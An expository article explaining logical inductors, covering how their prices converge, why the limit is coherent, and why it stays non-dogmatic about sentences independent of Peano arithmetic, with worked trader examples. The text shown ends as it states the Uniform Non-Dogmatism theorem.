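# What Logical Inductors Believe in the Limit: Coherence, Non-Dogmatism and the Gaifman Condition

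## What is a logical inductor, and what is its limit?

A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities daily, while a slower process produces proofs. By definition, if its probabilities are used as prices, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues stated this condition in *Logical Induction* (2016) and gave an algorithm that meets it.

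The probability that a logical inductor assigns to a sentence may rise and fall for a very long time, but it converges to a single value. The limit of the logical inductor, written P_∞, is the collection of these values for all sentences. It represents the inductor's beliefs after unlimited computation time.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

Someone may be unsure what a computer is about to print for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that nobody has looked at. This is empirical uncertainty, and only an observation can remove it. Or the person may know the program and the input but not have done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, and more computation is enough to remove it. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd.

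Mathematicians form estimates under logical uncertainty all the time. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that most people would give a probability of about one in ten to each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π, although the digit is not random. Similarly, someone who has not yet tried any divisors could reasonably give a probability of about 1/ln N that a very large number N is prime.

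Standard probability theory rules out such estimates. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. In the logician's sense of "implies", any statement implies a true one, so "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2. The same is true of every theorem, however long its shortest proof. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

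Yuan derives the same conclusion from three axioms. A probability assignment is coherent if it gives probability 1 to trivial truths, gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Once a reasoner has accepted the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so it has probability 1 from the start. Such a reasoner is logically omniscient, and Bayesian updating on a newly proved theorem would not change its probabilities.

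The classical defence of the laws of probability, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a reasoner whose odds break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together guarantee a loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) follows the philosopher Ellery Eells in objecting that this standard is implausibly strong, because a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. For example, if the reasoner offers ten to one against a digit being 7, a bookmaker who has computed that it is 7 can take the bet and cannot lose. Ian Hacking, and later Eells, called for a weaker standard, and logical induction supplies one by limiting the bookmaker's computing power.

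### Theories, completions and Con(PA)

A theory, written Γ, is a consistent set of axioms that a computer program can list. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of mathematical induction. A sentence is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Kurt Gödel showed that some sentences are independent of PA.

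A completion of Γ is a consistent extension of it that settles every sentence. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, describe the standard way to build one, the Lindenbaum construction. It starts with the theorems of PA and goes through all the sentences of the language in a fixed order. Each sentence is added unless the collection already refutes it, in which case its negation is added. A different order can produce a different completion. No computer can follow this procedure, because each step depends on whether a refutation exists among infinitely many possible proofs. In fact, Mercier and colleagues show that no program can list the members of any completion of PA. A completion is also called a consistent world, because it is a full account of what is true, given that the axioms are.

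The most useful example of an independent sentence is Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and a routine computation can check whether a given number encodes a correct proof. The language of arithmetic can therefore express Con(PA) as "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of PA".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if consistent, does not prove Con(PA). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents this as a special case of Löb's theorem, by which PA proves φ whenever it proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ". When φ is a contradiction, this conditional amounts to "no contradiction is provable in PA", which is Con(PA). So if PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove a contradiction. PA does not refute Con(PA) either. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, so its theorems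 are too, and the negation of Con(PA) is false of them.

Con(PA) is a Π1 (read "pi one") sentence, meaning it has the form "for all x, ψ(x)", where a computation can check ψ for any particular x. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is another. If a Π1 sentence is false, a computer that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a counterexample, and PA can verify it. Any Π1 sentence independent of PA is therefore true. Confirming a true Π1 sentence is harder, because no finite number of successful checks proves that ψ holds for all x.

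A Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", again with a checkable ψ. One example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every x there is a y larger than x such that y and y+2 are both prime. Another is the claim that a certain program halts on every input, where y is the number of steps the program takes on input x. Even a counterexample can go unrecognized, because it is an x for which the search for y never ends, and we may be unable to tell from the search alone that no y exists.

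Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA produces another consistent theory. Every completion of that theory contains the sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of PA". Yet PA proves that 0 does not encode such a proof, that 1 does not, and so on through all the ordinary numbers. A structure in which all these sentences are true must therefore contain an element larger than every ordinary number, called a non-standard number, that encodes the supposed proof. The axioms of PA do not exclude such elements. According to Yuan, a coherent reasoner who accepts PA is in effect uncertain which of the structures that satisfy the axioms is the "true" system of natural numbers.

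### Markets and traders

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., each containing the one before. D_n is the set of sentences proved by day n. In the standard example from Garrabrant and colleagues, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

A world is a way of labelling every sentence true or false, and each day the theorems revealed so far rule out some worlds. A world survives day n exactly when it makes every sentence in D_n true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. This test is deliberately weak, so a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both 7 and 8 can survive for quite a while, until the process reveals theorems that rule it out. If the process eventually reveals everything that Γ proves, the only worlds that survive for ever are the completions of Γ.

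A market is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on. P_n(φ) is the price on day n of a share that pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Prices are fractions between 0 and 1, and a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a market to a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner behind the market fills in one column a day and must buy or sell shares at those prices.

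A trader is a computer program that produces a trading strategy for each day. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. The strategy turns the prices up to and including that day into an order. For example, the order might be to buy three shares of φ and sell two shares of ψ, which costs a net 60 cents if φ is priced at 40 cents and ψ at 30 cents.

Strategies must also depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the order. For example, a trader may compare the prices of φ and "not not φ" and, if φ is cheaper by δ, buy δ shares of φ and sell δ shares of "not not φ". But the rule "buy one share whenever the price is under 50 cents" is not allowed, because the order jumps from zero to one share as soon as the price falls below 50 cents.

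Trading strategies must be continuous because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader would profit by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. If the trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

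### Exploitation and the criterion

After n days a trader has cash or debt, and a collection of shares. The value of these holdings depends on which sentences are true. In a world W, it is W(T_1 + ... + T_n), where T_i is the trade on day i. A trader exploits a market if the set of these values, taken over all days n and all worlds W compatible with D_n, is bounded below but not above.

Consider a market that prices "1+1=2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader who buys one share of it every day. Suppose the deductive process first outputs this theorem on day 100. By day 99 the trader has paid 49.50 dollars for 99 shares. In surviving worlds where "1+1=2" is still false, all of that is lost, and this is the most the trader can ever lose. From day 100, each share is worth 1 dollar in every surviving world, so on day n the trader is ahead by n/2 dollars, which is 50 dollars on day 100 and 500 on day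 1,000. If the theorem instead appears on day t, the loss never exceeds t/2 dollars and the gain still grows without bound, so the trader exploits the market.

By contrast, a trader who buys Con(PA) at 50 cents every day does not exploit the market. No proof or refutation of Con(PA) ever arrives, so on every day n, Con(PA) is false in some world not yet ruled out. In that world the trader has lost n/2 dollars, so its net worth has no lower bound, as exploitation would require.

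A trader can exploit mismatched prices even on independent sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences, neither provable, such that PA proves that at least one is true. Con(PA) and its negation are such a pair. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost 5 dollars in total. In every world, one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth 10 dollars together. A trader who can repeat this purchase every day exploits the market, even though the deductive process never settles any of the shares.

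The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market relative to a given deductive process. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor over that process, or over Γ if the process eventually reveals all of Γ. An efficient trader can still make some money, but not unlimited gains from limited risk.

The 2016 paper's main theorem is that, for any deductive process, some computable market satisfies the criterion. The proof constructs one with an algorithm that lists all efficient traders and makes copies of each with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, scaling down any trade that might overspend. It then merges the copies into a single composite trader, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total possible loss finite. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the composite. Each day the algorithm looks for prices that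 leave the composite with almost nothing to gain. To show that such prices exist, the proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the composite would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, within the range from 0 to 1. The rule is continuous because the trading strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the composite buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0, and neither kind of trade can profit in any world. A brute-force search finds fractions close enough to these prices that the composite gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gain is therefore at most 1 dollar, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

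Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm to show that the criterion can be satisfied; it is far too inefficient for practical use. Many different markets satisfy the criterion, and the theorems about logical inductors apply to all of them.

### Daily results and limiting results

Some of these theorems describe the price on day n of the nth sentence in a sequence, while others describe how the price of one fixed sentence changes as n grows. These prices can behave differently, even for closely related sentences.

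The basic result about daily prices is called provability induction. If an efficient program writes out an endless sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, …, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. For example, suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this in general, and takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. Let φ_n be "on input n the program returns 0, 1 or 2". PA can prove each φ_n from the program's run on input n, but that run may take vastly more than n days. Since φ_n is quick to write down, the market still prices it close to 1 on day n when n is large. If the price kept falling short of 1 by some fixed amount, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying a share and waiting for the proof before buying the next.

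This theorem implies that for any margin of error there is a day after which P_n(φ_n) stays within that margin of 1, but it gives no bound on how late that day can be. It also guarantees nothing about any particular day. If a logical inductor's prices were all changed to 0 on day 23 alone, it would still be a logical inductor.

The prices P_1(Con(PA)), P_2(Con(PA)), P_3(Con(PA)) and so on converge, as they do for every sentence, and their limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. This holds even though Con(PA) is true exactly when, for every n, the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has n or fewer symbols" is true. PA proves each of these sentences by a check of finitely many strings, and the price of the nth one on day n tends to 1 as n grows.

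Assigning theorems the right probability in the limit is easy, so limits differ in quality in how they treat independent sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, then switches to 1. In the limit, it assigns probability 1 to exactly the theorems. But it also assigns probability 0 to both Con(PA) and its negation, though one of the two must be true.

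For each sentence φ, P_∞(φ) is the limit of P_n(φ) as n grows. These limits obey the laws of probability. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe P_∞ as a probability distribution over the completions of Γ, so P_∞(φ) is the probability that a completion drawn from it contains φ. For a logical inductor over PA, P_∞(Con(PA)) is the total probability of the completions in which PA is consistent. The remaining probability falls on completions in which some non-standard number encodes a proof of a contradiction.

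## Do the probabilities settle down, and are they consistent when they do?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove in the same way that each price converges and that the limits obey the laws of probability. They suppose that a market lacks one of these properties and describe an efficient trader that would exploit the failure, so the market cannot be a logical inductor.

### Why each price converges

Suppose the price of some sentence φ never settles. Prices stay between $0 and $1, so the price must cross some fixed gap infinitely often, say from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back. A trader can buy one share when the price is under 40 cents, sell it when the price is over 60 cents, and repeat. Each cycle earns at least 20 cents, so after 5,000 cycles the trader has at least $1,000. The most it can ever be down is 40 cents, just after buying its first share, in a world where φ is false. Its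 plausible net worth is bounded below but not above, so the trader exploits the market.

This argument doesn't depend on whether φ is true, because the trader's profit is in cash and so is the same in every world. The deductive process never has to settle φ, so the price of an independent sentence such as Con(PA) must also converge. We also don't need to know in advance which price will oscillate, or between which levels, because there is a separate trader for every sentence and every pair of levels, and none of them can exploit a logical inductor.

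As described, though, the trader breaks the rule that orders must depend continuously on prices, because its order jumps from nothing to a full share as the price drops below 40 cents. It could phase in its purchases gradually, over several days if necessary, but then it has to limit its spending. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a price that stays low for 10 days, then for 100, then for 1,000, recovering after each spell. A trader that buys one share at 40 cents on every low day and sells the whole batch at 60 cents makes a profit on each batch. But by the end of the third spell it has spent 400 dollars on the new batch and has earned only 22 dollars from the first two. In a world where φ is false, it is 378 dollars down, and the possible loss grows without limit with later batches, so this trader does not exploit the market.

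The trader in the full proof always holds between zero and one share. With the levels used here, it does nothing while the price is between 45 and 55 cents. Below 45 cents, it buys a fraction of what it needs to reach one share, and this fraction rises steadily from 0 at 45 cents to 1 at 40 cents. Above 55 cents, it sells a fraction of what it holds, and this fraction rises steadily from 0 at 55 cents to 1 at 60 cents. At 43 cents, for example, a trader with no shares buys 0.4 of a share. If the price is 43 cents again the next day, it buys 0.4 of the missing 0.6 and then holds 0.64 of a share.

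To check that this trader still profits, value its holding at 50 cents a share. Every purchase costs at least 5 cents a share less than that, and every sale brings in at least 5 cents a share more. So the trader's cash, plus 50 cents for each share it holds, is at least 5 cents times the number of shares it has traded so far. Since it never holds more than one share, its cash alone is at least

0.05 × (shares bought and sold so far) − 0.50 dollars.

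Whenever the price moves from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, the trader goes from holding a full share to holding none and back, so it trades at least two shares. Its guaranteed cash therefore rises by at least 10 cents a cycle, half of what the cruder trader earned. The total still grows without bound, and the trader is never more than 50 cents down.

The theorem allows a price to cross the gap any finite number of times before it settles, and no program can compute a general bound on how long settling takes.

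### The laws of probability in the limit

The limit P_∞ is coherent if it meets three requirements:

- If Γ proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1.
- If Γ refutes φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

Convergence makes these easy to prove. If the limiting prices violate a requirement by some margin, then from some day on the daily prices violate it by nearly that margin. The deductive process also eventually reveals enough to establish the relevant theorem. So from some day s on, the prices violate the requirement and the theorem is available. The trader does nothing until day s and then places the same order every day, which is trivially continuous. The trader's program contains the number s, so the trader exists and is efficient even if nobody could work out what s is.

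Suppose that φ is a theorem but its price tends to 0.9. From some day on, the price is below 95 cents and φ is true in every surviving world, so a trader who buys one share a day gains at least 5 cents a day without risk. If Γ instead refutes φ but the price tends to 0.1, a trader can eventually sell a share every day for more than 5 cents and never owe anything on these shares, because φ is false in every surviving world.

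For additivity, let φ be "PA is inconsistent" and let ψ be "PA is consistent, but adding Con(PA) to its axioms produces an inconsistent theory". PA proves that these are not both true, but it refutes neither, by Gödel's second theorem applied to PA and to the enlarged theory. Suppose each costs 30 cents and "φ or ψ" costs 50 cents. A trader sells a share of φ and a share of ψ for 60 cents in total and buys a share of "φ or ψ" for 50 cents. In a world where one of the two sentences is true, the trader collects a dollar on the share it bought and owes a dollar on one of the shares it sold. In a world where neither is true, all three shares are worthless. The trader keeps 10 cents in both cases, so repeating the trade daily earns it 100 dollars in 1,000 days. If "φ or ψ" cost 70 cents instead, the opposite trade would also earn 10 cents a day.

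The trade is riskless only once the deductive process has shown that φ and ψ exclude each other. Until then, both sentences are true in some of the worlds not yet ruled out. In those worlds the trader owes 2 dollars and collects 1, so it loses 90 cents for each day it has traded.

Other familiar laws follow from these three. Since φ and "not φ" exclude each other and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, their limiting prices add up to 1. If Γ proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P_∞(φ) + 1 − P_∞(ψ) ≤ 1, and therefore P_∞(φ) ≤ P_∞(ψ). This law rules out uncertainty about theorems, which is harmless in the limit because every proof has appeared by then.

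In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the proof as the standard Dutch book arguments translated into the language of traders. The main change is that this trader profits from a logical fact only after the deductive process has revealed it.

### From sentences to completions

A coherent assignment of numbers to sentences also defines a probability distribution over completions. For each sentence φ, let [φ] be the set of completions that contain φ, and let its probability be P_∞(φ). If two sentences have the same set, Γ proves them equivalent, so P_∞ assigns them the same value and the definition is unambiguous. The union of [φ] and [ψ] is [φ or ψ], so by the additivity law, the probabilities of non-overlapping sets add up.

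However, many questions about completions do not correspond to any single sentence, such as how likely a completion is to contain every sentence on some infinite list, or to be one particular completion. Answering these questions requires countable additivity, which means that when infinitely many sets [φ_1], [φ_2], … do not overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities.

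Additivity for finitely many sets does not guarantee additivity for countably many. Consider the whole numbers, and give measure 0 to every finite set and measure 1 to every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. When two sets of these kinds don't overlap, the measure of their union is always the sum of their measures. But each single number has measure 0, while all of them together have measure 1. Similarly, the sets "all numbers above n" shrink to the empty set as n grows, yet their measure stays at 1. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result in measure theory, if the measure tends to 0 whenever a sequence of sets shrinks to the empty set, then it extends in exactly one way to a countably additive measure on all the sets that can be built from the original ones by complements and countable unions.

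Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, showed that coherent assignments extend to measures on completions, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues rely on. Mercier and colleagues give a modern proof, which uses the compactness of first-order logic to show that probabilities fall to 0 when the corresponding sets of completions shrink to nothing. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be sentences, each of which implies the one before, and suppose that no completion contains all of them. Then together they contradict Γ. A proof of the contradiction is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences. If φ_n is the last one it uses, then φ_n alone contradicts Γ, because φ_n implies all the earlier ones. Hence P_∞(φ_n) = 0, so the probabilities reach 0 after finitely many steps. Mercier and colleagues also prove the converse, that every probability measure on completions gives a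 coherent assignment to sentences.

Non-standard numbers matter here. Suppose we add to the language of arithmetic a symbol for the results of an infinite series of coin tosses, and let φ_n be "some toss lands heads, but none of the first n does". If we allowed only worlds in which every toss has an ordinary number, no world would belong to every set [φ_n], although none of the sets is empty. Completions in general include some in which the first heads comes at a non-standard toss, and these belong to every [φ_n]. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) applies the same extension theorem to a richer language and similarly points out that compactness fails for a restricted class of interpretations, roughly those in which every true existence claim has an example the language can name. Countable additivity then requires a further condition on the probabilities.

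### What coherence leaves open

Coherence determines the probability of every sentence that Γ proves or refutes, but it leaves a great deal of freedom on the independent ones. For any completion of Γ, giving probability 1 to the sentences in it and 0 to all others is coherent, and whether Con(PA) gets 1 or 0 depends on the completion. Averaging the assignments from a completion that contains Con(PA) and one that contains its negation, with weights 0.37 and 0.63, is also coherent and gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.37.

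Mercier and colleagues construct coherent assignments of both kinds and note that conditioning achieves nothing when every probability is 0 or 1. In the limit, a logical inductor always assigns independent sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but proving this requires another trader.

Coherence in the limit also doesn't constrain the probabilities on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claims that a certain program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on input 7. A reasoner could be 100% sure of both until it has run the program, and only then correct itself. It could do this for every computation and still be coherent in the limit.

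Computable procedures with a coherent limit existed before logical induction. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines the probability of a sentence as the chance that it appears in a random theory. A random grammar generates an endless sequence of sentences, and the process discards any that contradict those already accepted. A provable sentence never contradicts the list, so with probability 1 it eventually appears, and a refutable sentence is never accepted. If the list contains "A or B", it can never contain both "not A" and "not B", so either A or B eventually appears. The resulting list is in effect a randomly chosen completion, so the probabilities are coherent.

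No computer can run this process exactly, for the same reason that none can follow the Lindenbaum construction. Demski's approximation to the probability of A runs in rounds. In round t it draws random sentences until it draws A or "not A". After each draw it searches for a contradiction for time t, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. When the round ends, it records whether A or "not A" ended it. Each contradiction takes a finite time to find, so undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, and the proportion of rounds that end in A converges to the right probability.

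But if A is a theorem with a very long proof, "not A" can pass the consistency check in all the early rounds. Until the search is long enough to find the proof, the estimate may reflect little more than how often the grammar produces each sentence. So Garrabrant and colleagues put more weight on how early a logical inductor's probabilities become reasonable than on their coherence in the limit.

### Coherence before the limit

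It would be too much to ask for exact coherence on each day, since that would require knowing every theorem. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, proposed a weaker standard for a computable sequence of probability assignments. It concerns sequences of sentences that an efficient program can write out, and it has three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
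- If each φ_n provably implies φ_(n+1), then the probability of φ_n on day n converges.
- If, for every n, exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is provably true, then the sum of their probabilities on day n tends to 1.

The conditions apply even when the proofs that something is a theorem, or that three sentences exclude each other, are far too long to find by day n. For instance, if every φ_n is a theorem, we can take ψ_n and χ_n to be contradictions. Their probabilities tend to 0, so the probability of φ_n on day n tends to 1.

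Less obviously, the conditions also imply that if no two of the sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … can both be true, then the probability of φ_n on day n tends to 0. To see this, let ψ_n be "at least one of φ_1, …, φ_n is true". Each ψ_n implies the next, so the probability of ψ_n on day n converges to some number p, and the probability of "not ψ_n" converges to 1 − p. Exactly one of ψ_(n−1), φ_n and "not ψ_n" is true, so their probabilities must add up to nearly 1. The probabilities of ψ_(n−1) and "not ψ_n" already add up to nearly 1, so the probability of φ_n must tend to 0.

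Inductive coherence also implies coherence in the limit. A program that repeats the same sentence every day is efficient, and each sentence implies itself, so by the second condition every sentence has a limiting probability. Applying the third condition to φ, ψ and "neither φ nor ψ" then gives additivity. The converse is false, because the reasoner who stays sure of two incompatible outputs until it has run the program can be coherent in the limit without being inductively coherent. The same paper modifies Demski's procedure to sample random programs and treat their outputs as claims about which sentences are true. The modified procedure satisfies all three conditions.

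Logical inductors satisfy them too, and their prices for related claims also become consistent before the deductive process settles those claims. Take again the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Provability induction covers the claim that the output on input n is one of the three, but it does not determine the prices of the separate claims that the output is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose that on day n these cost 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.20 dollars and wait for the deductive process to reveal the output. Exactly one claim will be true, so the trader will owe 1 dollar and keep 20 cents. Until then, the deductive process may not have ruled out worlds in which all three claims are true, and in those worlds the trader loses 1.80 dollars. If it waits for each trade to settle before making another, it never risks much more than this. Such a trader would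 exploit any market whose three prices on day n kept adding up to 1.20 dollars. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the sum of its three prices tends to 1 dollar.

Garrabrant and colleagues generalise this result in a theorem called Affine Coherence. An affine combination is a constant plus a weighted sum of sentences, such as φ + ψ − 1. Its value in a world comes from replacing each true sentence by 1 and each false one by 0, and its value according to the market comes from replacing each sentence by its price. Let A_1, A_2, A_3, … be affine combinations that an efficient program can write out, with weights that do not grow without bound. The theorem is that

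lim inf (least value of A_n in any completion) ≤ lim inf P_∞(A_n) ≤ lim inf P_n(A_n),

where "lim inf" means the lowest level to which a sequence keeps returning as n grows. The corresponding inequalities hold for the highest levels, with the directions reversed. The weights may even depend on the market's prices, as long as they do so continuously.

The left inequality follows from limit coherence, because P_∞(A_n) is an average of the values of A_n over all completions and so cannot be lower than the least of them. The right inequality holds because, if the price of A_n on day n kept falling short of its limiting price by some fixed margin, a trader could buy A_n on day n and sell it once the price had risen towards its limit. The proof that each single price converges uses the same strategy of buying low and selling high.

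For the program with three possible outputs, the values of the three claims about input n sum to 1 in every completion, so by the theorem the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The theorem also covers inequalities. If a second program returns an error only on inputs for which the first outputs 0, then for large n the day-n price of "the first program outputs 0 on input n" is at least about as high as that of "the second program returns an error on input n". Garrabrant and colleagues also mention groups of seven sentences of which exactly three are true. The seven prices eventually sum to about 3, even while new evidence moves each one up and down.

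None of this ensures that the individual prices are accurate. If the output on input n is 2, the market may still price the three claims at 50, 30 and 20 cents on day n. These prices add up to a dollar, as they should when exactly one claim is true, but they don't identify the true claim.

Affine Coherence also applies to independent sentences. Let φ_n be "PA is consistent, and on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φ_n is provably equivalent to Con(PA), but proving this may require running the program, which can take far longer than n days. φ_n is true in some completions and false in others, so the range of its possible values doesn't constrain its price. But every φ_n has the same limiting price, P_∞(Con(PA)), so the price of φ_n on day n must converge to that number.

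## Why does the limit stay uncertain about what the theory leaves open?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit P_∞ of a logical inductor over PA gives every sentence independent of PA, such as Con(PA), a probability strictly between 0 and 1. They call this property non-dogmatism. Coherence alone does not guarantee it, because a coherent limit could give Con(PA) probability 0 or 1. Non-dogmatism is a logical version of Cromwell's rule, an older principle in statistics.

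### Cromwell's rule

Under Cromwell's rule, a reasonable person gives probability 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or logically true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A Bayesian updates on evidence by multiplying the prior probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis with prior probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. In Lindley's example, someone who gives probability 0 to the moon's being made of green cheese would remain unmoved even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

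For a reasoner who is uncertain about logic, Garrabrant and colleagues extend the rule to every sentence the reasoner has not yet seen proved or refuted. They trace this demand to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and several later authors, including Gaifman, repeated it.

Logical inductors break the extended rule. The algorithm in the 2016 paper assigns non-zero prices to only finitely many sentences each day, so infinitely many theorems have a price of 0 that day. A market can also make any errors on finitely many days and still satisfy the criterion. For example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are changed to 0. This follows from a theorem called Closure under Finite Perturbations, which states that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is.

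If "1+1=2" is free on day 23, a trader who takes 1,000 shares makes 1,000 dollars. But the trader can do this only once, and exploitation requires unlimited gains. The proof is complicated by the fact that orders may depend on old prices. For example, a trader might exploit the original market by buying, every day, as many shares of φ as the price of φ on day 23. If we change that price to 0, the trader never buys anything again. So the proof constructs a second trader, whose program contains the original prices for the altered days. This trader places the same orders as the first and pays different prices only on the altered days, so their net worths differ by at most a fixed amount. The second trader therefore exploits the altered market if the first exploits the original one.

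A Bayesian who assigns probability 0 to a claim can never raise it, but a market can, because its new price need not be a multiple of the old one. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that for a time assigns probability 1 to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. Non-dogmatism guarantees that the prices of sentences the theory leaves open do not stay at 0 or 1 or converge to either.

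### A trader who buys as the price falls

The theorem has two halves:

- If Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0.
- If Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1.

To prove the first half, suppose that Γ does not refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader buys one share when the price is below 1/2, a second when it is below 1/4, a third below 1/8, and so on. Since the price tends to 0, it eventually falls below each of these levels, so the trader makes every purchase.

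| Price is below | Shares held after buying | Total spent, at most | Net worth if φ is true, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1/4 | 2 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 1/8 | 3 | $0.875 | $2.125 |
| 1/16 | 4 | $0.9375 | $3.0625 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | $0.999 | $9.001 |
| 1/2^k | k | $(1 − 1/2^k) | $(k − 1 + 1/2^k) |

The trader loses at most 1 dollar in a world where φ is false, since its shares are worthless there, but its net worth grows without bound in a world where φ is true.

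Those gains count only if some world in which φ is true remains plausible on every day. The assumption that Γ does not refute φ guarantees this, because some completion of Γ then contains φ, and no theorem ever rules that completion out. The trader's plausible net worth is therefore bounded below but not above, so the trader exploits the market. If Γ did refute φ, the deductive process would eventually rule out every world in which φ is true. The trader would have bought only finitely many shares by then, and those shares, along with any it bought later, would be worthless. The price of a refutable sentence can therefore safely tend to 0.

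The second half follows from the first. If Γ does not prove φ, it does not refute "not φ", so P_∞(not φ) > 0. By coherence, P_∞(φ) and P_∞(not φ) add up to 1, so P_∞(φ) < 1. Γ neither proves nor refutes an independent sentence, so the sentence's limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

As in the proof of convergence, the trader in the full proof must buy gradually. For example, it starts buying the third share when the price drops below 1/8 and finishes once the price is below 1/16. That share costs at most 1/8 of a dollar, so the trader still spends at most 1 dollar overall.

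If φ is independent, the deductive process never settles these shares, but the definition of exploitation still counts their gains in surviving worlds. A trader could therefore exploit a market whose price for the negation of Con(PA) tended to 0, even though the negation is false of the ordinary natural numbers. By the theorem, the limiting price stays above 0 for every sentence that Γ does not refute, true or false. This is why the limit violates the Gaifman condition, which would require it to assign Con(PA) probability 1.

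Non-dogmatism rules out only the values 0 and 1. If the price of φ fell steadily to 1/1,000 and stayed there, the trader would buy nine shares, the last at a price just below 1/512, and then buy no more. Its plausible net worth would never exceed 9 dollars, so the criterion allows such a price.

In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues connect non-dogmatism with learning. The probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ, so it is undefined when ψ has probability 0. A non-dogmatic reasoner can condition on any sentence that Γ does not refute, including either Con(PA) or its negation, and the resulting probabilities are still coherent.

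### From single sentences to whole theories

Many theories have infinitely many axioms. PA does, because its principle of induction consists of a separate axiom for every property that the language can express. So does Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation for mathematics. Non-dogmatism applies to one sentence at a time, so it ensures a positive probability for any finite group of consistent axioms, but not for the whole theory.

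Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a theory Γ that contains only the axioms of logic, in a language with an extra symbol "∈". The axioms of ZFC describe how "∈" behaves if it means "is a member of". Suppose the limit gave each of these axioms a probability of 1/2, independently of the others. Ten axioms would then have a joint probability of 1/1,024, and twenty would have about one in a million. These probabilities are all positive, but they shrink to 0 as more axioms are included, so the probability of all the axioms together would be 0.

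A stronger theorem, Uniform Non-Dogmatism, rules this out. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be any list of sentences that a program can enumerate, and suppose that Γ remains consistent when we add all of them. Then there is a number ε > 0 such that

P_∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n.

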